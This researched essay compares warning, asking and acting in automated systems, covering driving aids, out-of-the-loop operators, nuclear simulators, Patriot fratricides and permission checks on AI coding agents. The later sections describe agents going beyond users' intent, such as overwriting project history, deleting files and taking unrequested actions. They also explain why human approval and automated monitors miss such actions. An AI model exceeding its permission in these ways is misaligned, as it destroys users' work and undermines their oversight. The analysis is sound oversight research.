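In the first case, the car ahead brakes sharply and the driver does not react. A warning prevents the accident only if the computer recognizes the danger, it recognizes that the driver is not braking, and the driver then responds properly. If these steps have probabilities of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.8 (illustrative values), the warning works about 75% of the time. Automatic braking does not need the third step, so it works about 94% of the time.

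This advantage follows from the model, because removing a step that sometimes fails can only improve the chance of success, provided that the brakes work, as Inagaki and Sheridan assume. The comparison is harder when the computer is wrong. False warnings and false brakings are equally likely in the model, but a false warning may only annoy the driver and weaken trust in the system, whereas a false braking could cause a collision from behind. Inagaki and Sheridan calculate the probabilities of these errors but do not weigh the harm they do. With the illustrative values, automatic braking would prevent 19 more accidents in every 100 dangerous moments than a warning would. Whether that justifies the false brakings depends on how many there are and how harmful they are.

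Automatic braking can also reduce false alarms, because the computer can wait for more information before it brakes. A warning has to come earlier, since the driver needs time to understand it and react. A machine that can act for itself can decide later and may therefore make a better decision.

The second case is a driver who is about to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming from behind. The computer could warn the driver, stiffen the steering wheel so that the driver has to push harder ("soft protection"), or temporarily ignore the driver's steering ("hard protection"). Hard protection prevents the most accidents, but it is also the worst option when the computer is wrong, because it blocks a safe lane change that a determined driver could still make under soft protection.

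Errors are more likely here because the computer has to infer what the driver intends, for example from glances at the side mirror. Some errors are harmless. A driver who was never going to change lanes may not even notice that the wheel has stiffened, but would notice an unnecessary warning.

Inagaki and two colleagues had earlier tested both cases in a driving simulator, with a computer that made no errors. Drivers who disregarded warnings had accidents that automatic action would have prevented. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes, even though it was safer than a warning. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a takeover when the machine does something they have failed to do, but may resist one that stops them from doing what they want. If so, the drawbacks of an intervention depend partly on whether it adds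 an action or blocks one, which a designer who counted only collisions would miss.

Calculations do not settle the legal question either. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to keep their vehicles under control in all circumstances. Inagaki and Sheridan observe that if this means the human must always be in control, automatic action is not allowed, no matter how many accidents it would prevent.

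### Sheridan's objections

Sheridan co-wrote two of these analyses, but in his 1988 lecture he warned that the criteria for a good decision, which such calculations need, may be "difficult or impossible to elicit" from a human supervisor. To choose between options, a computer still needs some basis for ranking them. Economists had developed utility theory to deal with this problem, but psychologists had cast doubt on whether it describes how people value things.

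The threshold for acting depends only on the ratio of M to F, so nobody has to put an absolute value on an accident. Rough estimates are often enough. With the other original values unchanged, asking remains the best option for any F between about 6 and 371, so an operator who can only put F, the loss from a false closure, somewhere between 10 and 100 can still tell that the machine should ask. Under time pressure that range would be too wide, because the machine should act if F is below about 25 and ask if it is somewhat higher.

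Designers can instead ask users how sure the program must be before it acts, rather than how bad each kind of error would be. LookOut let users set either. A user who tells a program to act only when it is at least 90% sure has implied that an unwanted action is nine times as bad as a missed one. Telling the user this ratio gives them a chance to reconsider. But this does not fully answer Sheridan's objection, because people whose preferences are unstable may choose unstable thresholds too.

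It can also be unclear which costs to count. Inagaki describes a computer simulation of a ruptured steam generator tube at a nuclear plant that compared approval, a veto window, and a system that acts and then informs the operator. The veto window gave the shortest expected time to complete the procedure, while acting and then informing gave the lowest mental workload, so choosing between them meant deciding how much delay to accept for a lower workload. Costs may also fall on different people. A driver who hates false braking and the pedestrian in front of the car would probably choose different values of F and M. Even with agreed costs, an operator who may face a disaster only once might rather limit the worst outcome than minimize the average cost. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value.

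Sheridan's second objection, in his 2014 article, is about defining when a machine should take over. He accepts that if a person must do something within a well-defined period, automation had better take control, at least to "buy time" for the person to recover. But he asks whether designers can define such situations well, and how long the automation should wait before taking over.

The take-off decision is easier to assign to the human or the machine than decisions in driving, because the crew know V1 before the aircraft starts to roll. Inagaki and Sheridan concede that a single danger threshold can hardly satisfy all drivers, who differ in skill and in how they judge risk.

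Inagaki's 2003 chapter describes three kinds of trigger for a takeover. A designer can specify a critical event, such as an engine failure. This is easy to program but takes little account of how well a particular operator is coping. The machine can instead measure the operator's workload or performance, but the measurement may come too late to help, and Sheridan doubts that it can be both quick and reliable. Finally, the machine can use a model to predict when the operator will need help, but it may not be possible to build a good enough model.

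Under the expected-cost comparison, the machine should in principle wait as long as the information it expects to gain is worth more than the chance of success it loses by waiting. For a car heading towards an obstacle, the wait must end while braking would still help. The right moment is harder to find if the machine doesn't know how quickly the situation is changing or whether the human is about to act.

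None of this helps with a situation the designer didn't foresee. Suppose a maintenance crew has opened a pipe at the chemical plant, and closing the valve would send gas towards them. If the designer considered only leaks and false alarms, neither M nor F includes this danger, and the calculation may favour closing the valve. An operator who knows about the crew would refuse. Asking the operator can therefore be more useful than the formula indicates, but only if the operator has time to answer and is following the process closely enough to remember the crew.

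## How people perform as machines get more authority

An operator is out of the loop when they no longer follow a process closely enough to take over quickly and correctly. At the chemical plant, an operator who had worked the valves by hand all morning would probably remember that a maintenance crew had opened a pipe, but one who had spent the morning watching a computer work them might not.

### What automation takes away from the operator

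The best-known account of how this happens is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She noticed that designers who consider operators unreliable try to replace them with machines, but leave them the tasks the designers can't work out how to automate, which are often the hardest. Operators also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails, using skills they rarely practice because the machine usually works.

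Manual skill fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has only monitored the process for a long time may perform like a beginner. After taking over, they may not know whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from their own clumsy correction. Yet people usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation.

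Operators' understanding of the plant also fades. They learn how a process behaves by trying things and seeing the results, and they recall most easily what they use often. In the early 1980s, former manual operators monitored many automated plants, and Bainbridge reported a concern that these plants depended on skills that later generations would never acquire.

Operators who only monitor also think less actively about the current state of the process. Someone who controls a plant by hand keeps predicting what it will do and deciding how to respond, and uses those conclusions in the next decision. This understanding takes time to build. Bainbridge mentions manual operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over from a computer within a minute must act with much less understanding of what the process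 is doing.

Automation can also hide the signs of a fault. If a tank leaks slowly and a controller keeps adding water, the level looks normal until the controller can add no more. People have little reason to look at a display that rarely changes, and Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching one for more than about half an hour. Making them write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks.

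Even an attentive operator may be unable to check a computer that decides faster, and from more information, than a person can. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough for the task, that judgment may not be good enough to check the computer either.

### The lumberjack effect

If Bainbridge was right, people should cope worse with a failure the more the machine had been doing for them. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes how some of them tested it in 2014 with a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier results) of 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree rises when a machine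 does more within a stage of a task, or when it covers later stages, such as choosing and carrying out actions.

The meta-analysis covered people's performance while the automation worked and after it failed, their workload, and their situation awareness (their grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next). The table shows each measure's average rank correlation with the degree of automation. A correlation of +1 means the measure always rises as automation increases, and −1 means it always falls.

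| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by the operators | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Only the benefit for routine performance is strong. Workload fell with more automation in six experiments but rose in two. Situation awareness fell in five experiments, rose in two and did not change in the other four. The correlations also don't measure the size of a loss, because the calculation used only the order of the conditions and treated differences that were not statistically significant as ties.

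The losses seemed to begin when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, more automation went with better routine performance (a correlation of +0.68) but worse performance after a breakdown (−0.90). A plausible reason for the losses is that people remember a situation better when they have had to decide what to do about it. The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same research group in Berlin.

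### Repairing a space capsule

One of those two is the first experiment in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). In it, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. The system kept oxygen, cabin pressure and other conditions within range until something failed, such as a valve that leaked or stuck open. The student then had to identify the fault, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand during the 60-second repair. As side tasks, students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

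The students worked in four groups of 14:

| Group | What the computer did after a fault |
|---|---|
| Manual | Nothing beyond sounding the alarm |
| Diagnosis | Named the fault |
| Advice | Named the fault and listed the actions to take |
| Action | Named the fault, listed the actions and carried them out if the student approved |

After a day of training, everyone worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. All four groups worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and the computer helped three of the groups in the middle three blocks. At the end of the fourth block, it gave its first wrong diagnosis, for an extra fault. The experimenters had warned the students that the computer was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses.

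While the computer was right, it helped a lot. Correct diagnoses rose from 81–86% to nearly 100% in the groups that used it, while the manual group averaged 91% over the same blocks. The action group identified faults in 20.9 seconds, compared with about 28 seconds for the diagnosis and advice groups, apparently because it accepted the computer's diagnoses sooner. All three groups received the same diagnoses. For the most complicated faults, the action group also skipped more of the necessary checks. Its capsule's oxygen level was out of range for an average of 103 seconds, compared with 143 for the diagnosis group and 138 for the advice group.

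When the students had to work by hand again, all three groups diagnosed faults at least as well as they had at the start. The only loss was in controlling the oxygen, where the action group had become slightly worse since the first block while the diagnosis and advice groups had improved. Manzey and colleagues call this evidence weak. Performance suffered only when the computer carried out the actions, not when it merely chose them, which is one stage later than in the meta-analysis. The action group fell behind in the one skill it had stopped practising, which fits Bainbridge's argument about practice better than a general loss of understanding.

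By contrast, six students in the diagnosis group, seven in the advice group and five in the action group followed the wrong diagnosis, a difference small enough to be chance. In the manual group, 13 of the 14 students identified the same fault correctly. So the computer's diagnosis alone misled some students, even though they kept all the authority to act.

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to detect the error. They spent no longer on each reading than usual, whereas the students who caught the mistake slowed down. Manzey and colleagues suspect that many of the 11 looked at the numbers without taking them in, as Bainbridge's operators might when filling in a log.

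### More automation is not always worse

If the stages of a task matter in different ways, a designer can't expect performance to change steadily from one level of automation to the next. Mica Endsley and David Kaber had reported uneven changes in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). They gave 30 people a simulated control task and varied whether the human or the computer monitored the displays, generated options, selected one and carried it out.

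People benefited most when the computer carried out the actions, but only under normal conditions. When the automation failed, those who had not been carrying out the actions recovered less well, which matches the later result from Berlin. When the human and the computer generated options together, performance was significantly worse than when either did it alone, so sharing that step was not a safe compromise. When the computer selected the option, people had a lower workload and *higher* situation awareness, although performance improved only slightly. The meta-analysis suggests that awareness should fall at that point.

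Another experiment, summarized by Manzey and colleagues, used essentially the same capsule task to compare a computer that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the operator vetoed them. After a complete breakdown, the people who had worked with the veto system did better. They had spent more time checking its diagnoses, possibly because the veto window gave them a fixed period for it. The two groups worked under different time pressure, so the result does not show that a veto window keeps people in the loop, but it suggests that the effect of a level of automation depends on how people use the time it leaves them.

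Situation awareness may not be the whole explanation either. The 2025 study *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* still presents the link between poor awareness and poor takeovers as a theory. In the capsule experiment, at least, students could diagnose faults well and still be out of practice at controlling the oxygen.

### Licensed crews in nuclear simulators

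Jamieson and Skraaning object that most of this evidence also comes from students, since only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone else. Their paper *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports a test with licensed nuclear operators. Crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-plant simulator, with a computerized procedure system that did different amounts of the work. During each scenario, a valve in the pressure relief system failed to close.

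More automation did not make the crews significantly worse at dealing with the valve, and it did not reduce their workload. Their situation awareness rose, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it would fall.

Other simulator studies gave similar results. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) reanalysed four of them, including an early version of the analysis above. In a 2009 study, automation took a plant from a cold start to 50% of reactor power while the operators helped when something failed. The researchers found 17 moments when a crew had probably lost track of events, but after experts examined these cases, they concluded that the expected losses were absent. In a 2002 study at the French utility EDF, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting workload, awareness or performance after failures. That study is less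 persuasive as evidence about experts, because most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators. They also worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system.

There are several possible reasons why the licensed crews did not show the lumberjack effect.

Experienced operators may keep enough skill and knowledge to cope, whatever the automation does. A study of air traffic controllers in the meta-analysis also found no effect of the degree of automation on any of the measures. But expertise does not always protect people. Manzey and colleagues describe a simulator study in which pilots had to deal with ice on the wings or tail. One computer aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, the pilots did worse than with no aid, especially with the one that recommended actions. Jamieson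 and Skraaning's table of studies in complex settings includes this experiment but lists only the benefit for routine performance.

A nuclear control-room crew has several people who can notice a problem, and a computerized procedure may show them where they are in a long sequence of steps. Both could help operators stay aware of what the system is doing. But the student and nuclear experiments differ in task complexity, expertise and type of failure, so comparing them cannot show which of these differences matters.

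Wickens and colleagues object that the valve in the study failed, not the procedure system. A working procedure system might well help people respond to a broken valve, but its own failure could still leave them unprepared. This objection is strong if the question is how people cope when they lose an aid. It is a weaker reason to ignore the study, because operators also have to cope with automation that works as designed but receives bad information or meets conditions it cannot handle. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson review three aviation events and argue against such a narrow definition of failure.

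The researchers assessed situation awareness by asking the operators which plant readings had been important. Wickens and colleagues reply that an operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, so the reported rise in awareness could be a rise in something else. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not test the whole trade-off. The operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty as automation increased. Their reports could reflect dislike of an unfamiliar system, but they address the disputed question more directly than the study's other results.

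The study had only eight crews, which limited its *statistical power*, the chance of detecting an effect that exists. In a simple comparison of two conditions with eight crews, a difference has to be very large (about 1.2 standard deviations) to have an 80% chance of reaching significance. The researchers later added data from two more scenarios and calculated a power of 94%, and the effects on response time and task performance were still far from significant. This makes a large loss in performance less likely. But power depends on the assumed effect size, and a loss too small to detect in a simulator could still matter in a plant where an accident would be catastrophic.

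The nuclear studies are a good reason not to apply the students' results directly to professional crews. But the most careful of these studies did not test what happens when the automation gives wrong instructions or stops, so they don't show that professionals can safely take over from automation at every level.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since compared two levels of automation in its own simulator studies. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust*, had participants act as reactor operators in three-person crews. The automation either needed their approval or acted unless they objected. Under the second arrangement, people responded faster in some tasks, but their workload did not consistently fall, and in some scenarios they felt more rushed, particularly during simpler tasks. Having a deadline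 to object may be why giving the automation more authority did not make the job feel easier.

### Choosing a level when failures are rare but severe

The right response to a failure depends first on how fast the failure develops. Bainbridge argued that if a failure can become serious within seconds and without warning, the response has to be automatic and reliable, whatever it costs. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, the plant should not be built. Operators can reasonably be the backup when they have several minutes to work out what is happening. When they have less time than that, but more than a few seconds, they may be able to delay the failure with a response they have practised until they can do it without thinking.

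For failures that leave people time to act, the expected-cost method can include how automation weakens their ability to recover. Suppose a computer diagnoses faults, and a designer is deciding whether it should also choose and carry out the repairs. In this invented example, the additional automation saves 1 unit of cost per run when all goes well. If the automation fails, operators who have been doing the repairs recover 80% of the time, and those who have only been watching recover 50% of the time. A failure without recovery costs 10,000 units.

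The additional automation then adds 0.3 × 10,000 = 3,000 to the expected loss from each failure, so it is worth having only if the automation fails less than about once in 3,000 runs. If a disaster is ten times as bad, the limit is about once in 30,000.

Greater reliability helps less than this suggests, because it also gives operators less practice at handling failures. With one failure in 10,000 runs, the additional automation has a net benefit of 0.7 per run. But if failures are so rare that the operators monitoring the system recover from only 10% of them, the net benefit falls to 0.3.

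It is also hard to know that a system is reliable enough. A system that fails once in 1,000 runs still has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 runs without a failure, so a clean record of that length can't rule out a failure rate three times the limit in this example. Estimating how well operators will recover is harder still. A designer can't get the 80% or the 50% from the rank correlations in the meta-analysis, and would have to measure recovery with the real crew and the real system, including recovery from failures of the automation itself.

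When the costs and probabilities are this uncertain and a disaster would be severe, it is usually safer to let the computer gather and analyse information but keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions. The evidence for keeping people involved is stronger for carrying out actions than for choosing them, and it comes mainly from students. People would still need to check the computer's analysis, as the students who followed a wrong diagnosis showed.

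Practice can restore some of the skills people lose to automation. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, where that isn't possible, giving them a simulator. At one plant she knew of, operators switched to manual control on the night shift when no managers were present. Practice should also include automation failures. Manzey and colleagues report from earlier research that people who had never seen an aid fail in training relied more on its diagnoses without checking them properly.

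In the example with one failure in 10,000 runs, training that raised recovery from 50% to 80% would be worth up to 0.3 per run, nearly a third of what the additional automation saves. A company may find it hard to keep paying for the training after years without a failure, but Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training.

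## Whether human approval works as a check

In the valve example, asking the operator was the best option partly because the operator refused 90% of unneeded closures. That figure was only an illustration, and researchers have often measured much lower refusal rates.

### What a refusal requires

Suppose an AI agent is tidying a user's files and asks permission to delete a folder that the user still needs. To save the folder, the user has to notice the request, understand that the command would delete that folder, have enough time to work that out, and be willing to say no. A user who manages each step nine times in ten will stop only about 66% of these deletions (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, if the steps are independent). A user who has already answered sixty requests that day will probably do worse at every step.

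A user's willingness to refuse is easy to overlook. Refusing holds up the work and leaves the user to find another way to get it done. The user may also suspect that the machine has information they lack, or worry about being blamed if they override it wrongly.

An agent that needs approval to delete anything can't do so while its user is away. Approval is a much weaker check when the user is present but distracted, because the agent usually waits for an answer, and the quickest way for a busy user to get it moving again is to click yes.

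Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on this kind of inattention in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little and so missing failures that a person doing the task by hand would have caught. It appears mainly when other tasks compete for the person's attention. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It causes errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice. The students who accepted the computer's wrong diagnosis in the space capsule experiment made errors of commission. Approving a harmful command is much the same error, because a request for permission is in effect a recommendation to go ahead.

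Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Both occurred in experts and beginners. Simple practice did not eliminate complacency, and instructions did not prevent automation bias, so telling users to review each request carefully is unlikely to help much by itself.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, used to require users' approval by default before running most commands. In August 2026 Anthropic began to replace these approval requests with "auto mode", in which a separate AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes an experiment comparing this automated check with human approval.

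A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment it had set up for the study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving it was harmless. Anthropic also ran the automated check on the same commands. The table compares the results. Anthropic reports the totals and the cases in which only the tester or only the automated check stopped the command, and the other two cells follow by subtraction.

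| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automated check blocked 89.0%. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed. Using them as a second line of defence would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

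Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic engineering post, calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue". Fatigue is a likely explanation, but Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor randomized the position of the dangerous command. Testers who click through requests without reading them would also reach their fiftieth request sooner.

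The 13.6% refusal rate may not hold for people in general. Anthropic sells the system that performed better, and it published the result while making that system the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been deleted. A programmer with months of work in the folder would probably look harder and know better which files mattered. But even a refusal rate several times higher would still let most of the dangerous commands run.

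Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because an AI model graded the harm and users chose their own mode, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work.

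Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones that customers depend on) themselves rather than rely on the automated check. In its engineering post, the company reports that an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses it examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's history to do it. An attentive user has an advantage over the check in such cases because they know what they meant.

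### What a low refusal rate does to the calculation

The expected-cost formula can show how much a refusal rate of 13.6% matters. Suppose that an action is needed with probability 0.3, that a missed action and a wrong action each cost 100, and that asking costs 1. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, so let 97% also be the chance that they approve a needed action. Asking then costs

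1 + 0.3 × 0.03 × 100 + 0.7 × 0.864 × 100 ≈ 62.

At the 5% refusal rate from late in the sessions, asking for approval leads to a loss of 68. That is only slightly less than the 70 from always acting, and more than twice the 30 from never acting. Asking would become the best of the three only if people refused about 60% of the bad actions. An automated check that blocked 89% of bad actions and almost no good ones would reduce the loss to about 8.

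Most of the proposed actions in this example are bad, unlike those in an ordinary coding session. If 99% were good and the other values stayed the same, letting the agent act without asking would lead to an average loss of 1. Asking would lead to an average loss of 4.8, mostly from interruptions and from needed actions that users refuse by mistake. Asking would be worthwhile only if the loss from a wrong action were more than about 2,900, or 29 times the loss from a missed one. With attentive users who refuse 90% of bad actions, this threshold would fall to about 440. Requests for approval make sense for the rare actions that could do that much damage, and even then most of their value depends on whether users read them.

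### Requests that people can understand

A user can read an approval request carefully and still be unable to see what is wrong with it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Some steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, but the agent has put the raw invoice rows in the file.

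Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests on 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The first version gave a short description of the action, and the second added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect just above the buttons. For the auditor, this meant telling the user that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

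Volunteers approved 55% of the bad requests with the short description and 24% with the combined statement. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether organizing that information helped further. The combined statement reduced bad approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

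Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions, each described in plain language. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks they had set, and seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to decide on every action blocked 60% of the unrequested ones and approved 94% of the necessary ones. They may have welcomed some of the assistant's initiative, since 30 of them let it phone the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, they blocked 68% of the unrequested actions.

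The next table puts these rates into the formula, with the same costs and the same 0.3 probability that the action is needed. Never acting would cost 30.

| Study and form of request | Bad actions refused | Good actions approved | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: single command | 14% | 97% | 62 |
| Hossain and colleagues: short description | 45% | 92% | 42 |
| Hossain and colleagues: exact details | 57% | 90% | 34 |
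| Yan: plain-language description | 60% | 94% | 31 |
| Hossain and colleagues: instructions and full log | 68% | 88% | 28 |
| Hossain and colleagues: combined effect stated | 76% | 86% | 22 |

Anthropic's experiment differed from the other two in more than clarity. Yan's and Hossain's participants only judged requests, while Anthropic's testers were also trying to write code. Parasuraman and Manzey associate complacency with competing tasks. Bad requests were also common in the two smaller studies, so participants had reason to expect them, whereas Anthropic's testers met one, perhaps after dozens of harmless requests. People who use real agents are in a position more like that of Anthropic's testers.

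Better requests also take longer to review. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 33 seconds with the combined statement, and people rated the work with the combined statement as considerably more demanding. At 33 seconds each, a hundred requests would take 55 minutes. Few users would keep that up, so a designer who makes requests more informative also has to send fewer of them.

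But asking people less often is not enough by itself. In Yan's second group, an AI model handled eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. These participants blocked 54% of the unrequested actions, no better than the people who saw all 18. The model had picked out the suspicious actions, but the requests for approval looked the same as before and included no reason for suspicion.

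Yan's third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the rules sent back to them, and blocked only 40% of unrequested actions overall. Perhaps setting rules made people feel that someone had already dealt with the risks. Yan's data can't confirm this, and some people joined the group after random assignment had ended. But the result fits poorly with the idea that people who postpone a decision will be firm later.

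### What users do with real agents

Programmers' accounts fit the experiments fairly well. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to save time.

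But about 77% of the same people said they looked more closely when an agent wanted to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. These are self-reports, and Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands that many programmers would say they check. Still, the answers suggest that people try to save their attention for the requests that matter.

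Many users turn off approval requests altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin in a mode that bypasses permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming people's files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but does not show what the script will do. Since the sample contains only cases of harm, it cannot show how often either problem leads to harm.

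A careful user would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless, so the 97% approval rate does not prove that users are careless. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks, which shows that people are willing to say no to an agent when they have an opinion about the question. The 39% is not a rate of catching harmful actions, because many of these rejections probably concern taste or missing requirements rather than danger. Claude Code's Plan Mode lets users edit and approve the plan before anything happens, and according to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, users tend to want to exercise judgment over the strategy more than over each step. But a plan can't cover everything, since the agent may run into something unexpected and improvise.

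Experienced users also rely more on interruption. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes usage data that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of work) compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

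That may well be a better use of their attention, but it is a different kind of check. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%), so they were mostly steering it. Steering works when a mistake develops over several minutes and somebody is watching, but a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone can interrupt it.

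### Vetoes under time pressure

The US Army's Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, offers both kinds of human check. In its semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorize each shot. In its automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units destroyed two friendly aircraft. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) examines how this happened. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the system since the late 1970s.

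The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, a Patriot battery wrongly identified it as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Both crew members died. The equipment that should have identified the aircraft as friendly had probably lost power, although FlightGlobal (2004) reports that it seemed to the crew to be working.

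The Patriot crew had about 60 seconds to decide whether to fire, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). They knew they had to decide, but they had little to go on besides the computer's label, and a strong reason not to refuse, because if the label was right, the missile was heading for them. The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the battery had followed its rules for self-defence. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. These accounts describe a crew that chose to fire, so the case is a warning about relying on human approval as much as about relying on human vetoes.

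After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before the system fired. They had units put their launchers on standby, so that Patriot could stay in automatic mode without firing. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But in automatic mode a ready launcher fires by itself, and one fired and destroyed a US Navy F-18.

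The officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. While the launchers were on standby, they would not fire if no one acted. After the order, they would fire unless someone objected, and the officer did not realize this. The officer could still have aborted the missile in flight, and an Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to do so. Hawley considered the recommendation unfair and an example of hindsight bias, since the crews in both incidents had done what the Army had trained them to do.

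Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in the early 1990s, so he is not neutral. But he does not argue that a person should authorize every shot. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for that, and *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) credits the automatic mode with successes against them in both Gulf wars. He objects that the mode gave crews few chances to influence the system's decisions and that the Army had not prepared them to supervise it. A general asked him afterwards how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and adding a veto button does not solve that problem.

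### Few decisions or many

Human approval is most likely to work when people make a small number of decisions, each worth half a minute's thought, and when the request makes the consequence clear. It also helps if the decision depends on something the person can judge better than the machine, such as what they meant by "clean up". A review of every command meets none of these conditions. Automated checks, backups and limits on the agent's access are better protection against the many small mistakes, even though they will miss some.

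No experiment has compared a few clear approval requests with many obscure ones, so this conclusion combines separate findings. The main evidence against expecting too much from a few clear requests is Yan's second group, who received only ten, in plain language, and still approved nearly half of the unrequested actions. A filter that sends an action to a person should at least show what made the action suspicious.

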